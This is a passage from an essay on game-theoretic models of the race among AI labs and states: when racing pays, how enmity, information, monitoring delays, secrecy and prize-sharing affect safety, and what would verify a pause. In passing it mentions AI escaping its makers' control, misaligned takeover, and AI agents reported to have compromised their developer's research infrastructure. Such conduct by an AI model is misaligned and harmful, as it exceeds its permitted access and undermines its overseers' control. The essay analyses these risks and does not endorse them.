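To avoid a race, the labs also need to agree about the risk. If Lab A estimates it at 20 percent and Lab B at 5 percent, Lab B will race whatever Lab A does, and Lab A's best response is to race as well. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gets a similar result from a different model, in which the most reckless player alone determines how much danger the group can settle on.

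Several lab leaders have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, which would place them in a stag hunt if they think a catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. It isn't obvious that they do. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that superintelligence could let the person in charge live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The public has much less to gain from any particular lab's victory. Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote in TIME in 2023 that it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it could matter a lot to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune. So the race can be a prisoner's dilemma for the people running it even when it is a mistake from everyone else's point of view.

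*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that countries' reasons to race to superintelligence are also reasons to think the race is extremely dangerous. A state races because it expects a decisive military advantage. But an AI that could defeat a superpower's military would threaten its own maker if it escaped control. Rivals would have a reason to attack before the project was finished, and whoever controlled the AI could dominate their own country. The paper concludes that both sides would prefer mutual restraint.

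They also explain why a state might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that if it doesn't build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will. If it considers Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control, it will build. An agreement that cut the chance of China building to below 10 percent would reverse the decision. RAND, an American research organization, is less hopeful. Using a model that also weighs the benefits of moving first against the risks, it suggests that incentives will continue to favor acceleration.

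### How much safety a leader can afford

Real labs don't only choose between racing and holding back. They choose how much testing, security and alignment work to do, and as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, a lab that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which became a journal article in 2016, model this choice with four rules:

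- Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. Nobody else's safety level matters.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e.

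The last quantity, e, measures enmity between teams. When e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by a gap D. If the leader chooses safety s and the rival stays behind, the rival's expected payoff is (1 − e)s. To overtake, the rival has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − D. Overtaking is worthwhile if

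s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as D/e, and no further, without giving the rival a reason to overtake. Since s can't exceed 1, a leader whose gap is at least as large as the enmity can afford complete safety. With a gap of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
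| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

The leader can't do better at e = 0.8. If it tried a safety level of 0.5, the rival would get 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 by staying behind and almost 0.3 by overtaking, so the rival would overtake. The leader has to cut safety to prevent this, although it would prefer to be careful and nobody in the model wants a disaster.

If the teams are tied, safety falls to zero even when there is only slight enmity between them, because either team can win by being slightly less careful than the other. I don't expect real labs to go that far, since nobody can measure capability or safety that exactly, but a close race could plausibly make them less careful.

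Enmity here means hostility to a rival's *safe* success, and doesn't include fear that the rival will be careless. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states counts as enmity because it would apply even if their AI worked perfectly. OpenAI once promised to stop competing with a careful project and assist it, which amounted to promising very low enmity. If Zarkesh is right that people at Anthropic have a motive to think badly of OpenAI, that motive could itself make the race more dangerous.

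Sharing the prize reduces enmity even if firms don't like their rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If firms valued the donations as much as their own profits, a pledge of half would cut enmity from 0.8 to 0.4, and a leader with a gap of 0.2 could double its safety to 0.5. A pledge of three quarters would allow complete safety. The pledge would help less if firms valued the donations less. Firms must also believe that the winner would pay, which is hard to believe if winning makes a company powerful enough to disrupt the courts.

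### More labs and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when there are more teams and when they know less. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and a high µ means that skill counts for more than skimping on safety. With µ = 2 and maximum enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
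| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. If teams know nothing about capabilities, each of n teams has a one-in-n chance of winning. Adding rivals therefore gives a team less to lose by making its own AI riskier, but doesn't change the benefit of a slightly higher score. When everyone's capability is public, danger tends to rise because more teams usually leave a smaller gap between the top two. More teams can reduce danger when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

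The more surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead has less reason to take a risk than one that knows it is just behind. But when enmity and µ are both low, publishing everyone's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Their result also applies only to knowledge of capabilities, not to knowledge of whether a rival is keeping a promise to slow down.

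In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between safety and speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

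Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms race despite the danger because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well take part and hope to win. In a made-up example, five firms with equal chances of winning compete for a prize worth 50, and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 40 percent if all five race and 38 percent if one drops out. A firm that races can expect 0.6 × 0.2 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, while a firm that drops out can expect −0.38 × 100 = −38. Every firm would be better off if nobody raced, but none gains by dropping out on its own. This illustrates the fourth belief of the dilemma, that one lab's halt won't stop the others.

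The race to finish first also gives labs a selfish reason to ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. An executive who calls for a law and then spends billions on the next model may therefore be sincere.

In this model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they can also allow enough safety work to lower the risk. Restricting computing power could increase the risk in that case. A credible commitment to caution by one firm can also help, because rivals should respond by slowing down.

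Models differ on whether more competitors make the race more dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model with calibrated speeds and finds that each lab races harder as others join. In Polborn's 2025 model, the danger comes from having at least two players, but additional players make everyone less reckless. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also wait too long so they can learn from a rival's experiments. I'd put more weight on the harm from going from one developer to two than from four to five. But a single developer would bring back the danger of an "AGI dictatorship" that worried OpenAI's founders, which a model that counts only accidents leaves out.

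### When developers copy whoever is winning

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to imitate whoever is doing better instead of calculating their best moves. A careless approach can then spread even if no developer works out that it is an advantage.

In this model, safe developers finish one step of work per round. Unsafe developers work faster, say 1.5 times as fast, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the final prize is close and much larger than the profits along the way, as people who expect AGI soon believe, the risk of a setback has two thresholds.

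If all developers are unsafe, they reach the prize v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − r, where r is the risk of losing it. Universal safety is therefore better for the group when v(1 − r) < 1, or r > 1 − 1/v. If being unsafe makes developers 1.5 times as fast, universal safety is better when the risk exceeds about 33 percent.

The other determines which behavior spreads. If a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival, being unsafe wins three times as much on average, before counting speed and risk. A safe developer shares the prize with a safe rival and gets nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and shares it with an unsafe one. With speed v and risk r included, safety spreads only if 3v(1 − r) < 1, or r > 1 − 1/(3v). That threshold is about 78 percent at the same speed as before (v = 1.5).

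Between 33 and 78 percent, everyone would be better off developing safely, but unsafe development takes over. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and think regulation helps there. Adding developers who start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move doesn't change the thresholds when the prize is close. When the prize is far away, each round's profits matter more, and safe and conditionally safe developers generally do better.

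When the risk of a setback is below 33 percent, unsafe development is best for the group, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could then do harm. I don't think this carries over to extinction. In their main model, a developer that suffers a setback loses only its own winnings. The thresholds stay the same when the other racers share the loss, but a real catastrophe would also kill bystanders, who had no share of the prize to lose. If their losses were counted, safe development would become best for the group at a much lower risk.

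There is a little experimental evidence on such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and to the opponent's actions. These findings are suggestive at most, because the race was short, the risk was private, and the analysis was exploratory. They do fit the idea that a lab that has just lost the lead is more worrying than a leader under pressure from behind.

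### Is racing good for the racer?

All of this assumes that winning benefits the winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing isn't in anyone's interest, including the likely winner's. They mainly dispute the view that the United States should race, and they begin by granting its supporters that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it the power to dominate everyone else, and that it matters greatly who controls it.

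They then argue that racing is much more dangerous than its supporters admit. Besides a takeover by misaligned AI, they list deliberate misuse, a preventive war, a cascade of social disruptions, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems that each do what they are told. Solving alignment would remove only the takeover risk. If each of the five dangers had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe (my number), the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23 percent, and solving alignment would only lower it to about 19 percent. Addressing the other dangers requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time and public discussion, and a race allows little of either.

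Racing also makes alignment research less useful. Much of it tests whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use if the developer can't stop. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. Safety research does need frontier models, as some people argue, but researchers also need enough time to study them.

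Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put their argument into a payoff table. On the racers' view, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. After counting the dangers, they reduce the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is still each side's best move, because racing alone (4) beats mutual restraint (3) and racing together (1) beats being left behind (0).

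The dilemma ends only if the payoff for racing alone, now 4, falls below the 3 for mutual restraint. Most of the dangers they list would threaten a lone racer too, which is one reason to lower that payoff. They also doubt that finishing first would bring domination. AI may improve in many small steps, in which case a country would need to be far ahead to dominate, and rivals can prevent that by stealing the model or sabotaging the data center. I find this more convincing for countries than for companies, because a lab can profit from winning by selling to customers, without dominating the world.

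The best argument for racing is that the other side will race anyway. If so, holding back leaves most of the danger in place and lets somebody else win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that no arms control agreement on superintelligence would be stable because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting. If AI rapidly improves itself, even a lead of a few months might become decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is an open question, and say they are unsure whether a country should race if it is certain that its opponent will.

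Their answer is that such certainty is implausible, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. In a follow-up, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could draw China into the race that the sprint is supposed to win. The reply is much stronger between labs, because OpenAI and Anthropic are plainly racing already. That doesn't show that racing is good for either of them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can be going as fast as they can when it isn't clear that speed serves even their selfish interests. But because the labs are already racing, an argument against starting a race won't be enough to stop them unless each also has some reason to expect the other to slow down.

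### What one-shot models leave out

In the Armstrong model, more safety always means less speed. Anthropic's race to the top is a bet that this is partly false, because careful practices attract staff and customers. Suppose these benefits restore half the speed a team loses to safety. A rival would then have to cut its safety by twice the gap to overtake, and the leader with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8 could maintain a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.25. Halving enmity would raise safety by the same amount. The model doesn't show whether recovering half the lost speed is realistic, and customers may never notice the practices that matter most for superintelligence.

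The model also considers only the winner's safety, although a lab in second or third place could cause a catastrophe too. A careful leader therefore protects people less than the model implies, but a lab also has less reason to race if its rival's AI might be lethal even after the rival loses. According to the LessWrong post, if this danger is large enough, holding back can become the best choice whatever the rival does.

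A payoff table that gives Anthropic or OpenAI a single set of preferences leaves out disagreement within the company. Hundreds of employees at competing labs have signed a statement asking for a slowdown, and they presumably feel less enmity toward each other's companies than those companies' investors do.

Players in a one-shot game move once, without seeing what the other does, whereas real labs release models every few months and can change course. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats a one-shot game between the United States and China, which ends in mutual sabotage, as the first in a series of interactions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can adjust their speed at every moment, and the same intermediate level of danger can lead to either a race or a shared slowdown.

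## When rivals would stop if they could see each other stop

In 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia wrote two papers on whether profit-seeking firms that can respond to each other's moves will hold back without a government forcing them. They cite an exchange at Davos that January in which the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer to slow down if their competitors did too.

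Both papers use the idea of a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe would occur given that none has occurred yet. A hazard of 35 percent a year means about a 30 percent chance of catastrophe within the year. The chance is a little lower than the rate because a catastrophe can happen only once.

### When it pays to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that improve their technology at the same steady speed until they decide to stop, which is permanent. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the danger is over, and they go on earning from what they have built. It is as if disaster strikes at some unknown level of technology, and whichever firm is ahead can trigger it for both.

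Consider a firm whose rival has already stopped. If it continues a little longer, all its future profits rise by some percentage, but it might lose all of them. It should therefore continue as long as

proportional growth in its profits > hazard.

If development raises the firm's profits by 30 percent a year, the firm continues when the hazard is 20 percent and stops once the hazard passes 30 percent. This rule holds however much the firm values later profits compared with earlier ones, because the possible gain and the possible loss are both shares of the same future profits.

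Suppose both firms are still developing, are equally advanced, and have just reached the point where either would stop if the other did. If one stops, the other sees it and stops too. Each firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and it prefers that to both continuing. So neither firm goes past this point in any equilibrium, meaning any pattern of behavior in which no firm could do better by changing only its own plan. The same reasoning works with more than two firms, since each one that stops knows the rest will follow.

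There is also a floor, because the last firm to stop goes at least as far as a firm whose rival never got started. This follows from Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage a firm gains from its own progress. The firms can stop together only at the ceiling. Between the floor and the ceiling, they stop at different times, because if both planned to stop at the same moment, each would prefer to carry on alone for a while and gain a lead.

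The ceiling can still be far too late for anyone who cares about more than the firms' profits. If the unit of time in one of the paper's examples is a year, the hazard starts at 20 percent a year and doubles about every 21 months. The floor is at 1.9 years and the ceiling at 3.5. Seeing each other perfectly keeps these firms from racing forever, but in one equilibrium both stop exactly at the ceiling, and by then there is a 78 percent chance that the disaster has already happened.

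### Why a stop has to be noticed

Suppose instead that when one firm stops, its rival takes some time to find out. Until then the rival keeps developing, so the firm that stopped falls behind, loses its customers to the rival, and still faces the danger.

Invented numbers show how much the delay matters. Say that a firm's own development raises its profits by 30 percent a year, its rival's development lowers them by 10 percent, and the hazard is 35 percent a year for as long as anyone is developing. The firms discount future profits at 25 percent a year. With the paper's formulas, each dollar of a firm's current yearly profit then leads to this much in total:

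| What happens | Total value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | $4.00 |
| Both race until disaster | $2.50 |
| It stops, and the rival notices after 6 months on average | $3.33 |
| It stops, and the rival notices after 2 years on average | $2.50 |
| It stops, and the rival never notices | $1.43 |

Both firms would much rather stop together than race. But suppose a stop takes more than two years on average to notice, and each firm expects its rival to keep racing until the rival notices that it has stopped. Each firm then does best to keep racing, so neither ever stops and disaster is eventually certain. Fudenberg and Koh point out that this is the worst equilibrium but not the only one, since the firms could still stop together if each confidently expected the other to.

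The longest average delay that still makes stopping first worthwhile is

(hazard − own gain + harm from rival) / (discount rate × own gain),

which here is (0.35 − 0.30 + 0.10) / (0.25 × 0.30) = 2 years. At a hazard of 50 percent it would be four years. Greater danger makes cooperation easier, since the firms have less to gain from racing and more to save by stopping.

When detection is fast, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. Each firm would still prefer to stop second, though, so both may continue past the ceiling for a while, waiting for the other to stop. The wait is short because the firm that stops second gains only a brief lead, while both lose from every extra month of danger. The expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the detection delay.

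### Trusting a rival that might never stop

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop, whatever the rival saw. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but a lab that saw no danger in AI would behave the same way. Reasonable firms then have two ways to end the race. Both can stop on a set date, or one can stop first and hope the other follows.

Suppose each firm thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its rival is reasonable, and keep the other numbers from the example. The expected value of each plan depends on how long a firm takes to notice that its rival has stopped:

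| Average delay | Stop on the set date | Wait for proof that the rival stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | $3.49 | $3.47 | $2.18 | $2.50 |
| 18 months | $3.49 | $3.53 | $2.43 | $2.50 |
| 6 months | $3.49 | $3.63 | $2.95 | $2.50 |

A set date works only if stopping on it is better than waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. With a 30-month delay, it is barely better, so the firms can stop together, though they could also end up racing forever. With an 18-month delay, a firm does better to keep developing until it has proof, so the set date doesn't work. Stopping first isn't worthwhile either, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With a six-month delay, the set date still doesn't work, but stopping first is better than racing forever, and the chance that two reasonable firms both race forever is at most about 10 percent.

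Better monitoring can at first hurt cooperation. A firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped risks less by waiting to see, and if both firms wait, neither stops. In the paper's example, the technology is far more dangerous and each firm gives its rival only an 8 percent chance of being reasonable. Cooperation then fails when firms take between about 7 months and 2.3 years, on average, to find out whether a rival has stopped.

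The temptation to wait is small, however. With a delay of 18 months, a developer gains only about 5 percent of one year's profit by waiting for proof instead of stopping on time, so an expected fine of that size would remove the incentive to wait. Fudenberg and Koh don't include fines, but the small gain suggests that an agreement with even modest penalties could avoid the problem.

In general, the model's outcome depends on how much firms trust each other to be reasonable. When trust is low, every equilibrium is an endless race. When it is intermediate, reasonable firms may stop at once or never. When it is high, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. Better monitoring shrinks the intermediate zone from both sides and can eliminate it, but it can't replace trust altogether. In the example with invented numbers, even if a rival would notice a stop instantly, a firm would need to be at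 least 42 percent sure that the rival was reasonable before stopping first.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Lab leaders mostly talk about pacing, which means slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this case by letting each firm choose any speed from zero up to a maximum and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and in institutions, advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' maximum speed. There is a hazard only while the leading firm is above the threshold. The hazard may grow with the firm's distance above it, and it continues during a pause because the existing models remain.

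Say that a firm's profits grow at rate a from its own progress at full speed and shrink at rate b from its rival's. If both race, each firm's profits grow at a − b, but both firms face the hazard. If both advance exactly as fast as the safety threshold, their profits grow at only g(a − b), without danger. Pacing therefore costs each of them (1 − g)(a − b) in growth, and it pays more than racing if

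effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing as unattractive as the actual hazard, which may rise over time. If safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed (g = 0.5), and a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 a year, profits grow by 20 percent a year if the firms race and 10 percent if they pace. Both firms then do at least as well by pacing as by racing if the effective hazard is 10 percent a year or more.

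This compares two things the firms might do together. The paper also gives two cutoffs for what each firm will do on its own. The lower one is also 10 percent. Below it, pacing can't last, because a firm that races can guarantee itself at least what it would get from a joint race, whatever its rival does. Above it, pacing can be an equilibrium, for example if each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever if the other ever speeds up.

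But racing can also be an equilibrium when the effective hazard is above 10 percent. It stops being one only when the hazard exceeds (1 − g)a, which is 15 percent here. If a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what, slowing to the speed of safety means giving up (1 − g)a in growth to avoid the hazard until the rival catches up. The harm from the rival's progress, b, doesn't affect this choice because the leader suffers it either way.

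| Effective hazard | Can both racing be an equilibrium? | Can lasting pacing be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Yes | No |
| 10% to 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 15% | No | Yes |

Between the cutoffs, the firms are much like players in a stag hunt. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because firms lose less by pacing. If safety advanced at 80 percent of the firms' maximum speed, the cutoffs would be 4 and 6 percent. Safety research could therefore make a slowdown more likely and also make each model safer.

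However, the firms pace only if safety is not too far behind when they start. If their models are already well above the threshold, they first have to pause until safety catches up. During the pause they give up growth, and their existing models remain dangerous. With the same discount rate of 25 percent and constant hazard of 12 percent, two tied firms would wait at most about seven months, and would race if catching up took longer. At a hazard of 30 percent, they would wait almost three years. Lifland's group thinks that safety needs many years. If so, two such firms might never start waiting for the sake of profit alone, even at a hazard high enough to keep them pacing once safety had caught up.

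### Models that rivals can't see

Labs can test each other's public models but not the internal ones, which may be far more capable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore assumes a fixed lag between when a firm builds a model and when it releases it. A firm that secretly breaks a pacing arrangement can race for the whole lag before its rival finds out. The rival then races too but can't undo the lead.

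Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the lag, and above the upper one it can survive any lag. Between them, it lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the same example numbers, the longest lags are:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 10.5% | 8 months |
| 11% | 17 months |
| 12% | 3.2 years |
| 15% or more | Any |

Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is barely high enough to justify slowing down. That is probably the usual situation when labs first consider it, since growing danger would prompt them to.

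The model may understate the problem because it assumes that hidden capabilities bring neither profit nor risk until the firm releases them. In practice, unreleased AI systems already help to build their successors, so a secret lead could grow much faster than the model allows. They can also cause harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they compromised its research infrastructure in July. It is less clear whether this early harm makes the problem worse. It makes a secret race dangerous before anyone can respond to it, but the firm running the race also faces the danger sooner, which makes cheating less attractive.

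Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with employee-like access to a lab).

### When the fear of coming second wins

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and its model is the source of the "suicide region" in the Lowy Institute article. In the model, two states compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if the AI is safe, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it isn't.

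Suppose a state gains 100 points if it deploys first and the AI is safe, loses 10 by deploying, and loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, whichever state caused it. If the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the state that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130, and its rival can expect −0.2 × 1,000 = −200. Deploying first is therefore 70 points better than coming second. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the expected payoffs would be −1,930 and −2,000, and the difference would still be 70. The risk of catastrophe lowers both payoffs equally, so in Tan's model no amount of shared danger can deter either state.

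Fear of a catastrophe can even make states hurry. If each state thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, coming second is worth −300, and the advantage of deploying first rises from 70 to 170. Tan calls the extra 100 a "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so a state that is more worried has more reason to rush. The argument that the more careful developer should deploy first is most dangerous here, because both states can believe they are the more careful one. Tan also concludes that a limited disaster would not slow the race merely by showing everyone that the danger is real.

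The result depends on what a state expects to happen if it waits. Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first and leaves out the case in which both hold back, treating the opponent's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". If the rival might also hold back, leaving both at zero, waiting is better than deploying when the chance of that is above 35 percent. For the catastrophe that is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 3.5 percent. Once restraint can influence the rival, a greater danger makes waiting more attractive, as it does for Fudenberg and Koh.

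Their model also gives Tan's result if nobody ever notices a stop. In the earlier example, a firm that stopped unnoticed got $1.43, compared with $2.50 from racing, and stopping would remain the worse choice at any level of hazard.

The models differ mainly over whether a player that holds back can expect its rival to do the same, not over whether danger deters people. Tan's assumption seems too pessimistic for labs that follow each other closely. It is more plausible near the end of a race, when one side is about to gain a decisive lead and the other has no time to see how the leader will behave.

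Tan similarly distinguishes between early and late monitoring. Early on, monitoring can calm both sides by showing that neither is close to deploying AGI. Later, it may reveal that one side is about to finish, and the other may then deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with a way to share the prize, since an even split would remove the advantage of being first. The risk of a last-minute rush is also a reason to reach an agreement early, while monitoring still shows both sides that they have time.

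### What labs would need to know about each other

A lab would first need to know that a rival has really stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, news of a stop may arrive late, but it is never false. A real lab could announce a halt and carry on in secret, and how easily others could catch it depends on what it was doing. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models with the computing power of fewer than eight high-end AI chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, and testing them at scale takes far more computing power, which is easier to detect. It would therefore be easier for a lab to prove that it had stopped large training runs than that it had stopped looking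 for better methods.

Enforcing a limit on computing power will probably get harder. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model, so the limit would have to fall over time. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies detecting hidden computing capacity as the part of enforcement most likely to fail as limits get lower.

Labs would also need to detect cheating soon enough to respond, and the time they have may shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower at first gets about four fifths of its progress from the leader's discoveries and would lose that source as the gap closed, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. But computing power keeps growing while both countries pause, so two years into a pause, a secret sprint would take less than six months. In this illustrative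 scenario, the agreement can last for about 19 months, after which deterring a secret sprint would take more monitoring than the countries are willing to pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start.

If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Rival American labs are probably closer to that case, so they would need to detect cheating faster than the two countries would.

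Even complete monitoring of a rival's chips and internal models wouldn't show a lab whether the rival would stop if the lab did. That depends on who makes the decision at the rival, how much danger they see and how much pressure they are under from investors. Public promises about what a lab would do if others stopped could help, provided that it would face serious consequences for breaking them.

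### How real labs differ from the firms in the models

Fudenberg and Koh prove most of their results for two firms. The argument for a ceiling works for any number of firms, but only if all of them are reasonable and immediately see when another stops. Trust is harder to achieve in a larger group. If a lab has four rivals, each with an independent 80 percent chance of following its lead, the chance that all four will is only 41 percent, and one holdout is enough to keep the danger going.

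The firms in both papers know how great the danger is and agree about it. Real labs have no reliable way to measure it, and when they disagree, the more worried lab may not be able to tell whether its rival is reckless or just more optimistic. Evidence that convinced both labs of how great the danger is could therefore help them cooperate as much as better monitoring would.

In both papers, the firms also care only about profit, so a disaster costs them only their future earnings. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society, as many people at the labs say they do. But a founder who thinks a rival would misuse superintelligence, or build it less safely, has a non-financial reason to stay ahead, which could make pacing harder to sustain.

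*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that the danger ends when development does. This may be wrong if the models that labs have already built could escape or be stolen. Fudenberg and Koh work out what changes if the danger lasts. Stopping then can't remove the existing hazard, only prevent it from growing, and a firm stops when

proportional growth in its profits ≤ yearly rise in the hazard / (discount rate + hazard).

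Suppose development raises profits by 20 percent a year and the hazard by 10 percentage points a year, and the discount rate is 25 percent. The firm stops if the yearly increase in hazard, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard, exceeds the growth in profits. At a hazard of 10 percent, this ratio is 0.10 / 0.35, or about 29 percent, so the firm stops. At a hazard of 35 percent, it is 0.10 / 0.60, or about 17 percent, so the firm continues, because it already expects to lose everything soon and has little left to protect. If this is right, labs that wait until the danger is severe may have less reason to slow down than they had earlier.

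## How much competition speeds development, and what one lab's restraint achieves

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* how much faster labs go because they are rivals, and how much safer people would be if only one lab held back. Fudenberg and Koh work out when rivals would slow down together, but they don't estimate either of these effects.

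The numbers are for a hypothetical scenario. Gan takes the most important ones from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In that example, three companies developing at full speed take 18 months to go from AI that automates engineering to AI that outperforms every human expert, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. These figures are the forecasting group's judgments, and Gan assumed most of the other numbers or chose them to fit these.

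### Three uses for the same chips

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute (chips, data centers and electricity) among serving customers, capability research and safety research. In the baseline, customers get 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety 5 percent. The safety share is fixed, so a lab chooses only how to split the rest between customers and capability research, and it keeps the same split for the whole period.

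Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and better models make research more productive, so progress accelerates. At full speed, the labs need about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and 3 months for the second. But quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, and a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each stage, so a lab that halves the share of its compute spent on research takes 22 months to cover the full scale instead of 18.

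Using a powerful model adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk because nobody yet knows its properties. Both risks grow with capability, and three quarters of the total risk in a full-speed takeoff falls in the last three months. A year of safety research at the baseline share cuts both risks at every later stage to 36 percent of what they would have been.

A lab that slows down reaches each stage with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months with models that may already be dangerous. Gan calls the net benefit the "value of a month", the amount by which total hazard falls when slower research delays the end of the takeoff by one month. Total hazard is the monthly hazard rate added up over the whole period. A full-speed takeoff has a total hazard of 139 percent, which means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe (1 − e^−1.39 = 0.75).

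At full speed, a one-month delay would lower total hazard by 8.3 percentage points, from 139 to about 131 percent. The extra knowledge would remove almost 11 points, and the longer exposure would add 2.6. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent.

Gan assumes the dilemma's third belief, that going slower lowers the risk. If safety research taught the labs nothing, the value of a month would be negative, and they would have no reason to slow down with or without an agreement. In the AI Futures Project's example, the risk is 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would have the same effect.

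### The prize and the hazard externality

Suppose a common rule (a limit that binds every lab at once) sets the same research share for all three labs to maximize their combined expected payoff. The only drawback of another month's delay is then that profits arrive a month later, which Gan values at 0.25 percent a month. The labs should therefore keep slowing down until the value of another month's delay has dropped from 8.3 to 0.25 percent.

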